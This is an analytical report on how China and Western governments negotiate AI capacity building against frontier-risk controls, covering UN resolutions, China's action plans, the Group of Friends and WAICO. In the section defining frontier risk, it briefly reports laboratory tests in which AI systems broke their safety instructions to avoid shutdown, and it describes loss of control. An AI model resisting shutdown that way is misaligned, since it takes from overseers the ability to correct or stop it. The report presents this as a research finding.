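# AI capacity building and frontier-risk controls in negotiations between China and the West

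## Two priorities in AI diplomacy and where they meet

Governments began to negotiate seriously over artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, with different priorities. China has asked the world to treat unequal access to AI as a central problem, and it has built a UN resolution, an action plan and a new treaty organisation around that demand. Several Western governments prioritised the risk that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe. The United States did too until 2025, but has since talked mostly about adoption and exports. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the American speaker stressed adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution).

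The difference is over which priority comes first. Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, two academics in Shanghai, make the case for development in an opinion piece for the Chinese state outlet ECNS (2026), writing that for most poorer countries AI is "not primarily a risk to be contained but an opportunity to be seized". They also write that governments must uphold safety, as long as nobody uses it as a pretext for cutting countries off from the technology.

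### Frontier risk and capacity building

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of catastrophic harm from those systems, through either misuse or loss of human control. For example, a person with no laboratory training could misuse a model to plan and troubleshoot the production of a dangerous pathogen, or a criminal group could use one to attack a power grid. Loss of human control means that a system acts against the instructions of the people who run it.

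Forty scientists and other experts assessed both dangers in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They warn that advanced AI may let novices do harm in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. They also cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The test conditions were artificial, and the experts say only that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, was blunter, calling the risks already "too high" (UN News, 2026).

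Capacity building is help that lets a country use, develop and govern AI itself. It covers training, computing power, data, models and institutions. Typical examples are a joint doctoral programme between a leading university and one in a poorer country, and a grant of computing time to local developers. A finished tool is seldom enough on its own. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The United Nations panel credits this result partly to an existing care network that could treat the patients the software flagged.

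Some capacity building is also safety work. The same experts include national and regional AI safety institutes and technical secondments for regulators among the things that would help developing countries. They argue that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa, for example, might run through mobile money in a local language. Governments need to be able to test models in their own languages to find such faults.

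Open-weight models support capacity building but make frontier risks harder to control. Anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere, and the developer cannot withdraw it. But the developer also cannot see or stop misuse, and users can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

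### The AI divide in figures

The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, skills, data and influence over AI. Computing power is the easiest of these to count. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers (large installations of linked AI chips), China held 15%, and the rest of the world held 10%. The United Nations panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim. They exclude any supercomputers that firms and states keep secret.

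Europe, Japan and the Gulf states are all inside that last 10%, so very little is left for most developing countries. China has a fifth of the American total, but 1.5 times as much as all other countries combined. The gap between the two leaders is smaller when counting models instead of machines. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

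The supply of chips is even more concentrated. NVIDIA in the United States designs the most advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia manufactures them, and ASML in Europe makes the machines that print them. At several steps like these, a single firm has 80% or more of the world market. This concentration lets a few governments affect nearly every buyer of AI chips through export controls, which are rules that restrict the sale or transfer of a technology abroad.

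For the divide in political say, diplomats nearly always cite one number: 118 of the UN's 193 member states take part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which a group of experts wrote for the Secretary-General and published in September of that year. They sampled seven texts or processes:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
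- the AI principles of the G20, the group of large economies (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024).

Of the 118 absent states, 48 are in Africa, 44 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None are in the group of Western European and other states. China is not among the 118 because it belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration.

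The number is accurate for what it measures, but people often read too much into it. The experts deliberately left out UN instruments, including two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and an ethics recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. They found that only the seven members of the G7 had joined every initiative in the sample, but no other country could have done so because the sample included a G7 statement. Several of the initiatives are open to new members, so a state may be absent because it chose not to join or lacked the staff. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI responded that this openness might not bring in enough countries fast enough. It also warned that its own analysis would probably be out of date within months. UN News (2025) repeated the count a year later, and the scientific panel did so again in 2026, although it describes the position in 2024.

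The same experts also estimated that AI capacity building needs $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of what private investors spent on AI in 2023. They believed that no existing global fund had the size or mandate to provide that money.

### The right to development and the Group of 77

Arguments about the divide often rest on the claim in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* that every person and all peoples are entitled to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. On 4 December 1986, 146 states voted for the declaration, the United States voted against it, and eight states abstained: Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

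The Declaration itself does not bind anyone, as the international lawyer Surya Subedi explains in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introductory note for the UN's legal library. It sets no specific course of action and does not spell out who owes what to whom, and "development" has no settled meaning. Those who see more legal force in the right point to its recognition elsewhere. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty of 1981, already contained it, and in 2010 the African Commission recognised it in a case that campaigners for the Endorois people brought against Kenya. States repeated it at the Rio conference on the environment in 1992, where the United States recorded its objection, and at the Vienna conference on human rights in 1993. But the African Charter binds only its African parties, so it gives nobody a legal claim on American or Chinese chips.

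Lawyers also disagree about whose right it is. The Declaration places the human person at the centre, which makes each state answerable first to its own people. But it also refers to peoples and to a duty on states to co-operate, and Subedi accepts that one can read it as giving states claims against other states. In the case of AI, the first reading could support a citizen's complaint that her government had neglected digital education. Only the second would let a government claim that a foreign export control violates its right to develop, and that argument would still be political.

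The right to development divides states more now than it did in 2008. The UN General Assembly's *Right to development* (1992) passed without a vote. *The right to development* (2008) drew 182 votes in favour and 4 against, with 2 abstentions, while *The right to development* (2020) drew 135 in favour and 24 against, with 29 abstentions. Drafts change from year to year, so the drop in support may reflect new wording as much as new doubts about the principle. Even so, a negotiator who puts the phrase into an AI text brings this dispute into the negotiations.

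Most of the states that invoke the right work through the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members. "Developing countries" here means the states that identify themselves that way at the UN. Many writers call roughly the same set the "Global South", though that label has no membership list. The group lists China as a member, but Beijing says that it supports the group without belonging to it, so joint statements are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". Chinese diplomats can therefore support a joint position without joining the coalition that negotiates it.

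### What the UN's two AI bodies may do

Since 2025 the UN has had two bodies with both priorities on their agenda, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created them through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General proposes and the Assembly appoints. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from any one country, and China and the United States each have two. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Ressa of the Philippines. The Panel reviews existing research and issues one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not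 prescribe it. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

All member states may attend the Dialogue, together with companies, researchers and civil society. It meets once a year for at most two days and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs proposed four themes for the first session, including "Bridging AI divides" and "Safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The mandate goes no further than asking the co-chairs to seek "common understandings" on priority areas among governments in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, inspect laboratories or provide funding, and the Assembly confined both to non-military AI. The Assembly may decide on their future in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which member states first promised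 to create them.

Before the first session, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues write that governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity building first, and that most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking is unsurprising because developing countries make up most of the UN's membership, and it does not show how Western governments ranked the two. The results do suggest that the dispute is between states and outside experts as well as between China and the West.

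The two agendas already overlap on the scientific side through Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report is part of a series that the governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned to review the risks of general-purpose AI.

### Timeline, October 2023 to July 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | China puts forward its Global AI Governance Initiative. The UN Secretary-General forms the High-level Advisory Body on AI. |
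| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. |
| 21 March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a text that the United States drafted. |
| 1 July 2024 | The Assembly adopts resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building, a text that China drafted. |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact. |
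| December 2024 | China and Zambia begin to co-chair the Group of Friends, an informal UN group on AI capacity building. |
| February 2025 | China signs the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The United States and Britain decline. |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly sets up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. |
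| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. |
| 25–26 June 2026 | At a Pax Silica summit, the United States and 34 other countries sign a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. |
| 1 July 2026 | The Scientific Panel releases its preliminary report. |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva. |
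| 16 July 2026 | Representatives of 29 countries sign WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. |

Two questions remain open until the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. One is whether devoting money, diplomatic attention or open models to one priority sets back the other. The other is whether governments could trade one priority for the other by making agreement on one depend on agreement on the other, which negotiators call issue linkage. The most direct form would be conditional access, in which a country would receive computing power, models or aid only if it accepted stated safety obligations.

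## What China's proposals ask for and where they place safety

Any trade between access and safety would have to start from what China has requested. Its requests appear in a series of nonbinding texts from October 2023 to July 2026. Most are China's own proposals. The exception is UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, which Chinese diplomats took through four rounds of consultations with other states, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

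Translation makes China's proposals harder to interpret. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and the official English versions switch between the two. When Chinese officials pair "development and security", "security" may mean models that behave as intended, protection against attackers, or the security of the state.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

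Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the text published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for open-source release of AI technologies, aid to developing countries and a greater say for them in AI governance. It also supports UN talks on a new international institution to govern AI.

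China objects to "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain, a description that fits American controls on chip exports. It says that firms selling AI abroad should obey local laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate another country's public opinion or interfere in its politics.

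Safety, broadly defined, takes up at least as much of the text as access. China wants countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", to test AI systems according to their level of risk, and to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also wants "R&D entities" (the organisations that build AI) to make their systems more explainable and predictable and to keep AI always under human control. This is the most direct demand on developers in any of China's proposals up to the end of 2025. But it applies equally to frontier laboratories and makers of shopping chatbots, and it includes no capability threshold, outside inspection or penalty.

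Both halves of the initiative restated earlier Chinese positions. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) had already called for human control in AI research and opposed exclusionary practices. Chinese officials therefore did not adopt the language of human control just for the Bletchley summit.

Days after Xi's announcement, China sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). It filed the letter under several General Assembly agenda items, including those on biological weapons and cybercrime. This choice shows some awareness of severe misuse, although the initiative mentions neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks. China submitted the same initiative to a UN commission two years later in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority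 theme* (2025), so it remains current policy.

### Resolution 78/311 and its American predecessor

The UN General Assembly adopted the United States' resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), before China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The two resolutions have much in common.

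| | 78/265 (United States) | 78/311 (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Sponsors | The United States and more than 120 others | More than 140 |
| Scope | Non-military AI only | Non-military AI only |
| Digital divide | A resolve to bridge it "between and within countries" | The same words |
| Human rights | Respect for rights at every stage; a call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Respect for rights in general terms; no call to stop using any system; no mention of privacy |
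| Sovereignty | Word absent; respect for "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches" | Word absent; respect for "national needs, policies and priorities" |
| "Non-discriminatory" business environment | Part of a paragraph on the private sector | A paragraph of its own |
| Safety measures | Testing before deployment, incident reporting, risk monitoring, physical security | A general aim of minimising risks; advice to weigh the risks of open-source AI |
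| Frontier developers | One mention of "advanced" systems, in a clause on sharing information | None |

Support for the American and Chinese resolutions overlapped. The first list of sponsors on the General Assembly's draft of the American text has 55 states, among them Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia, which later worked with China on capacity building. China is not on that list but supported the resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, and described the American resolution as "more general" than China's. In the same remarks he criticised an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

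China had to accept softer language than it uses on its own. In 2023 it claimed "equal rights" to develop AI, but in resolution 78/311 the General Assembly wrote only that states "should enjoy equal opportunities", and added respect for intellectual property. Neither resolution contains the phrase "right to development" or mentions sovereignty, which China stresses in its own texts. China's 2023 complaint about coercive measures probably survives in weaker form, as a note of concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development.

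The paragraph in resolution 78/311 on a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" uses nearly the same words as the earlier American resolution, although it looks like a Chinese objection to export controls. In the American resolution, the Assembly recognises a need for governments, companies and civil society to collaborate on such an environment, while in 78/311 it calls upon "the international community" to provide one. A Chinese diplomat can cite the 78/311 paragraph against chip controls, but it is a weak legal basis for the complaint. Neither resolution mentions export controls, and both leave technology transfer to "mutually agreed terms", so a supplier may refuse.

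The two resolutions differ most on safety. Paragraph 6 of the American resolution, 78/265, has 17 sub-paragraphs, and several describe measures familiar to regulators, such as finding and fixing risks before deployment and letting outsiders report incidents. The Chinese resolution has no equivalent measures. Its preamble reaffirms 78/265, however, so its sponsors can say that they added to the existing safety measures without replacing any.

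The American resolution did not deal with frontier risk as such either. It refers to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", but not to biological weapons or loss of control. When states adopted it, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, spoke of "existential, universal challenges" and gave the example of deepfakes that undermine political debate, SC Magazine reported. In 2024 China and the United States differed at the UN mainly over human rights and ordinary product safety.

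In resolution 78/311, the General Assembly encourages developed countries, and "developing countries in a position to do so", to offer more training, technical help, joint laboratories and technology. The second phrase fits China, which can give aid under it without calling itself developed. The resolution specifies no sum of money. In it, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General for one report on the problems of developing countries, which he must write "within existing resources".

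### The capacity-building plan of September 2024

China turned the resolution into a list of offers within three months. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All on 25 September 2024, at a UN meeting that China hosted with Zambia. The full text is in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. China set five goals for all countries:

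- **Infrastructure:** better and more compatible AI and digital infrastructure, with help for countries of the Global South to gain real access to AI.
- **Industry:** use of AI in manufacturing, farming, the green transition, climate work and biodiversity, according to local conditions.
- **Skills:** AI in education, exchange and training of specialists, public literacy, and protection of the digital rights of women and children.
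- **Data:** lawful cross-border flows, possibly through a global sharing platform, with privacy protection and more diverse, less biased data sets.
- **Safety:** compatible frameworks, standards and governance for assessing risk, under the UN and with regard to developing countries' interests, together with joint risk assessments of AI research and applications.

It then listed ten actions of its own:

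1. Develop AI infrastructure and build joint laboratories with other countries.
2. Co-operate on AI models, on supply chains, and on applications in poverty reduction, health care, agriculture, education and manufacturing.
3. Work with other countries on AI for green development, climate change and biodiversity.
4. Set up an international platform for capacity building, share good practice among firms, and build open-source communities "in a responsible manner".
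5. Run short and medium-term training programmes for developing countries, and share teaching materials.
6. Strengthen co-operation on human resources, and hold 10 workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.
7. Promote public AI literacy, with a particular focus on the digital rights of women and children.
8. Develop language and data resources, and counter racial, algorithmic and cultural discrimination.
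9. Improve data infrastructure and promote fair use of global data.
10. Co-ordinate AI strategies, share policies and techniques for testing, evaluation, certification and regulation, and address ethical, safety and security risks jointly.

Only the sixth action has a number and a deadline. In nine of the ten, China is "ready to" do something, which commits it to very little. The plan doesn't specify a budget or an amount of computing power.

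The safety goal is more ambitious than the corresponding action. A joint assessment of AI research, taken literally, would let foreign experts examine work inside Chinese and American laboratories. China's own ten actions do not include such an assessment, and the corresponding action offers only to exchange policies and methods. That could still help a country that wants to set up its own testing body. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing and sat on the UN's advisory body, treats safety and governance as "vital components" of capacity building in his commentary for the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*.

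Neither the goals nor the actions contain the phrase "human control", although Wang used it when he presented them. Terrorism and organised crime, which China named in 2023, do not appear either.

### Two plans in 2025

In July 2025, the foreign ministry released China's next text, the broader *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. It has 13 points, with safety tenth and capacity building twelfth. In the tenth point, China proposes a system for testing AI risks, stricter management of riskier uses, exchange of information about threats, and emergency plans. It also calls for secure development standards, ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, and research to make models easier to interpret. Elsewhere in the plan, it suggests safety guidelines for open-source communities and regular safety checks on AI in public services.

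These proposals are more concrete than those of 2024, and they include tools that specialists in frontier risk also want. But China does not tie them to the most capable systems or say who should carry them out. They usually begin with "We need to", and "we" could mean governments, firms or both.

Two phrases in the plan matter for any later bargain. China supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", so it accepts that some technology is too sensitive to share, but it doesn't say which. Under capacity building, it proposes platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, which would let one country accept another's test results. This would work only if developing countries had testers that other countries trusted, which gives richer countries a safety reason to train them.

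Two months later China proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which is almost entirely about adoption. It consists of five campaigns, for public well-being, technological progress, industry, culture and talent. Safety has no section of its own and comes up only once, in a wish that "high-quality development and greater security reinforce each other". Control and misuse do not come up, and China asks nothing of frontier developers.

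### Xi's speech and the plans of July 2026

Safety became prominent again when Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 and made it the second of four points in his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control" (Xi, 2026). Near the end, he asked for measures that would "forestall loss of control".

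He also repeated the demand for access, urging governments to help countries of the Global South build capacity and to avoid "new historical injustice in AI". He said China would provide 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, and let 30 countries use MAZU, its weather-warning system. As in 2024, none of the numerical pledges concerned the safety of AI itself.

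In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. He had given a similar warning about future technologies in general that January. She also notes that he distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which may show concern about flaws in the design of models as well as in their use. But "control" has meant many things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati doubts that the speech proves concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

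Chinese ministries released several plans at the same conference, including one on AI ethics guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan covers ethical governance throughout an AI system's life, controls that vary with risk, flexible regulation, co-operation across the industry and a favourable social environment. The ministry promised to make governance training more accessible, with a focus on developing countries. It also intends to promote open-source tools for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias.

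The ethics plan includes separate oversight for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and for AI in physical machines such as robots, according to MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026). Agents raise the question of human control more directly than chatbots do, because they act with less supervision. China's internet regulator also proposed an initiative on agents that day, with common standards and safety measures, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). The published summaries of both documents include no rule about catastrophic misuse.

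The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, added an action plan with eight initiatives, including one on safety governance. According to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), this initiative would set up open platforms for sharing good practice and promote international co-operation. The foreign ministry had proposed the same thing in nearly identical words a year earlier, so Chinese officials had not made the general idea more specific.

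### Development and security together

Wang (2024) gave the fullest version of the argument behind these texts in a speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. He listed ethics, safety, standards, capacity building and institutions as parts of AI governance, and called a "biased or selective approach" neither advisable nor feasible. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, similarly rejects the idea that governance is "solely" about controlling risk.

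The practical argument is that a government needs some capacity of its own before it can test AI systems and enforce safety rules. The moral argument is that a country without access to AI is already losing medical, educational and economic benefits. Its government therefore has little reason to treat a possible future catastrophe as the only harm that counts, especially if the proposed remedy would further delay its access.

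Most Western governments could accept this much, since they accepted most of it in resolution 78/265. But "equal emphasis" on development and security does not help when the two conflict. Suppose a developer wants to release an open-weight model that would help rural clinics but would also give novices better instructions for making a pathogen. A government that cares equally about both aims still has to decide whether to allow the release, and none of the Chinese texts contains a rule for that decision.

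China also argues that governments must not use security as a pretext for denying technology to others. Wang said that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony", and he told countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate". Xi asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The complaint is persuasive when a restriction is much wider than the danger cited to justify it. However, governments that restrict a technology nearly always believe, or at least claim, that their reasons are genuine. China offers no test for telling a pretext from a real concern and names no body that could apply one.

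China may face the same accusation. It has already excluded "sensitive" technology from open exchange, and Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models. She cannot tell whether the motive would be safety or a fear of losing know-how. If such limits took effect, buyers in developing countries could challenge China as it now challenges the United States.

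Still, the argument does not rule out safety obligations. China objects to rules that one state or a small group imposes on others. A testing requirement that all states helped write and that applied equally to Chinese and American firms would be consistent with China's published positions, though China might still refuse it for other reasons.

### Whether the safety language is decoration

A sceptic can point to the AI+ initiative, which mentions safety in only one phrase, and to the 2024 safety goal, which has no target or date. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics. She thinks this has begun to change as Chinese models approach the frontier, but she cannot yet tell whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

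The sceptical reading does not fit China's 2023 initiative, which set out duties for developers and named terrorist misuse, or Xi's speech, which put safety before capacity building. It also fits poorly with China's domestic policy. Chinese regulators have made rules on generative AI for several years, focusing on model registration, content moderation and data handling, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). In May 2026 three government agencies issued a policy on agents. In the same month, the country's main cybersecurity standards committee published ethics and safety guidelines that stress human leadership over AI, the World Internet Conference (2026) reported. The guidelines are a reference document without legal force.

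Three more measures followed in July, on ethics, agents and AI that imitates people. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes them as a move from broad principles towards detailed rules based on risk. China probably would not regulate its own companies this closely if it talked about safety only for diplomatic purposes.

China's domestic rules do not show a comparable effort against frontier risk. Lu says China concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build those applications on. Content rules can stop a chatbot from insulting the government without making it harder to misuse for a cyberattack. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese firms may publish. If that happens, domestic policy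 would come closer to addressing frontier risk, but she also expects China to keep supporting open source.

The safety language in China's proposals has substance, but most of it concerns risks other than catastrophe. A Western negotiator who wanted controls on frontier AI could quote Xi on loss of control, the 2023 initiative on human control and the 2024 plan on joint risk assessment, but would have to propose nearly all of the detail, including which models a rule covers, what their developers must test or report, and who may check the results.

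## How China delivers capacity building

China uses two international bodies to organise the help it has promised: the Group of Friends, which it chairs with Zambia at the UN in New York, and WAICO, which its founders were still setting up in Shanghai in November 2026. China has also made pledges of its own, such as Xi's 5,000 training places, and can deliver those without either body.

### The Group of Friends

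At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of member states with a shared interest in one subject. One or two chairs usually call the meetings and set the agenda. The group cannot pass resolutions or bind its members, and it receives no money from the UN budget, so its results depend on what the chairs and other willing states contribute.

Representatives of more than 80 countries and several UN agencies attended the first meeting of the Group of Friends on 3 December 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. Zambia sent Prudence Kaoma, a senior finance ministry official, who expected the group to help bridge the AI divide. China set up the group to implement resolution 78/311 and its own capacity-building plan of September 2024. This pairing is convenient for Beijing because it links China's plan to a resolution that the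 General Assembly adopted without a vote.

More than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended a meeting at UN headquarters on 5 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Fewer countries attended than at the founding meeting in 2024, but the two are hard to compare because a founding meeting tends to attract states that only want to see what is on offer. The speakers included a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Experts gave talks on AI in engineering and on computing in deep space, though deep-space computing is not an immediate need for a ministry that lacks basic computing power.

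According to Fudan University, delegates praised the group and hoped it would set up further co-operation frameworks and adopt practical measures. The praise is weak evidence because the account comes from a Chinese university and the delegates were guests of the chairs. Their hopes are more informative because they show that, seventeen months after the group began, some of the states it was meant to help were still asking for practical steps.

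### Workshops promised and workshops held

At the same meeting, Fu (2026) said in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that the group had so far held four open meetings, as well as three workshops in China that brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. He also announced a workshop in Zhejiang, China, for the end of that month, on AI skills and governance in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs was to co-host it, which would give the UN some say over the programme.

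These figures do not fit well with an earlier count. A year before, Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, reported two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. If those two were among the three workshops counted in 2026, the third had fewer than 20 participants. A third workshop of similar size to the others would have brought the total to about 270. Fu may have counted different things in the two years, for example all participants in 2025 and only government representatives in 2026.

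The starting date of the tally is also uncertain. Fu spoke in 2026 of "two years since its establishment", but the group was then 17 months old. He had counted the 2025 seminars from the adoption of resolution 78/311 in July 2024. If he did so again, the tally may include an event from before the group existed.

China promised in its September 2024 plan to hold 10 workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Fu's tallies account for at most three. The events did not have to run through the Group of Friends, so courses by Chinese ministries or universities could have made up the rest. But Fu mentioned the plan in both speeches without saying that China had reached ten or was about to, and he would have had good reason to say so if it had. His omission makes it doubtful that China kept the promise, but does not prove that it fell short.

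Fu's descriptions of the workshops suggest that they are closer to study visits than to technical courses. In 2025 he described them as places to share good practice and discuss global AI governance. In 2026 he said that the group's work had let participants see the momentum of AI development at first hand. A study visit can help officials decide what to buy or whom to contact, but it will not teach them to train a model or test one for dangerous behaviour.

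Neither speech presented safety as part of the group's purpose. In 2026 Fu, the group's chair, set out three points for its future: wider use of AI in industry and public services; practical co-operation on open-source technology, computing power, data and talent; and support for the UN's two AI bodies. He did not use the words "safety", "security" or "risk" in that speech or the 2025 one. Both were short opening remarks, and the sessions themselves may have covered more, since the Zhejiang workshop had governance in its title.

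### Five thousand training places

Xi promised 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year. If they were split evenly among the 130 or so members of the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight a year and fewer than 40 in total.

This would still be a large increase on what the Group of Friends has done. Fu's figure of nearly 200 participants works out at roughly 110 to 140 a year, depending on whether one starts from the resolution or from the group's first meeting. The new programme would be seven to nine times as big. (The comparison leaves out any foreign officials whom China trained through other channels in the same years.)

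The value of eight places depends on the country. Lesotho has about two million people, and a few trained officials each year could staff most of a small AI office there. In Brazil or Indonesia, the same number would make little difference outside a single agency. The value also depends on what counts as a place, because the pledge covers both training programmes and seminars. A place at a three-day seminar in Shanghai and a place on a six-month machine learning course could each count as one of the 5,000.

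The programme's cost is probably modest. If each place cost $20,000 in travel, lodging and teaching, a generous figure for a short course, the programme would cost $20 million a year. That is about 6% of $350 million, the UN advisory body's lowest estimate of annual capacity-building needs. The estimate also covers needs other than training, and computing power is likely to cost far more than training.

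China could use some of the course places for AI safety without changing the pledge. If one in ten went to people who test AI systems for a government, 100 testers a year would attend Chinese courses.

### Regional centres and the weather-warning system

Unlike a course, the regional AI application centres that Xi promised in the same speech could keep equipment running, employ local staff and continue answering questions after the first group of trainees has left. But each centre has to be in one place, so the other members of the grouping would gain little unless they could send people there or use its machines remotely. The word "application" suggests that the centres will help countries use existing AI systems more than build or examine them.

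The offer of MAZU, the weather-warning system, will be the easiest of the three pledges to judge. A country's weather service already knows how many hours of warning it gives before a flood, and can compare that figure before and after adopting the system. The benefit would depend on whether warnings reach people who can act on them, regardless of any improvement in AI strategy.

### What the WAICO agreement sets up

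WAICO is more ambitious than the Group of Friends because it will have legal standing, staff and a budget. Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". Twenty-nine states signed that day, and 38 had signed by November.

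Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI for people's benefit and make it available to all
- to expand international co-operation and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development
- to bridge the AI divide by making AI technologies and services easier to obtain
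- to address AI's risks and impacts together, and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and tasks it with running a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, and with strengthening co-operation on capacity building. It is also to align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source work, support the UN's efforts on AI governance, and co-operate with other international organisations.

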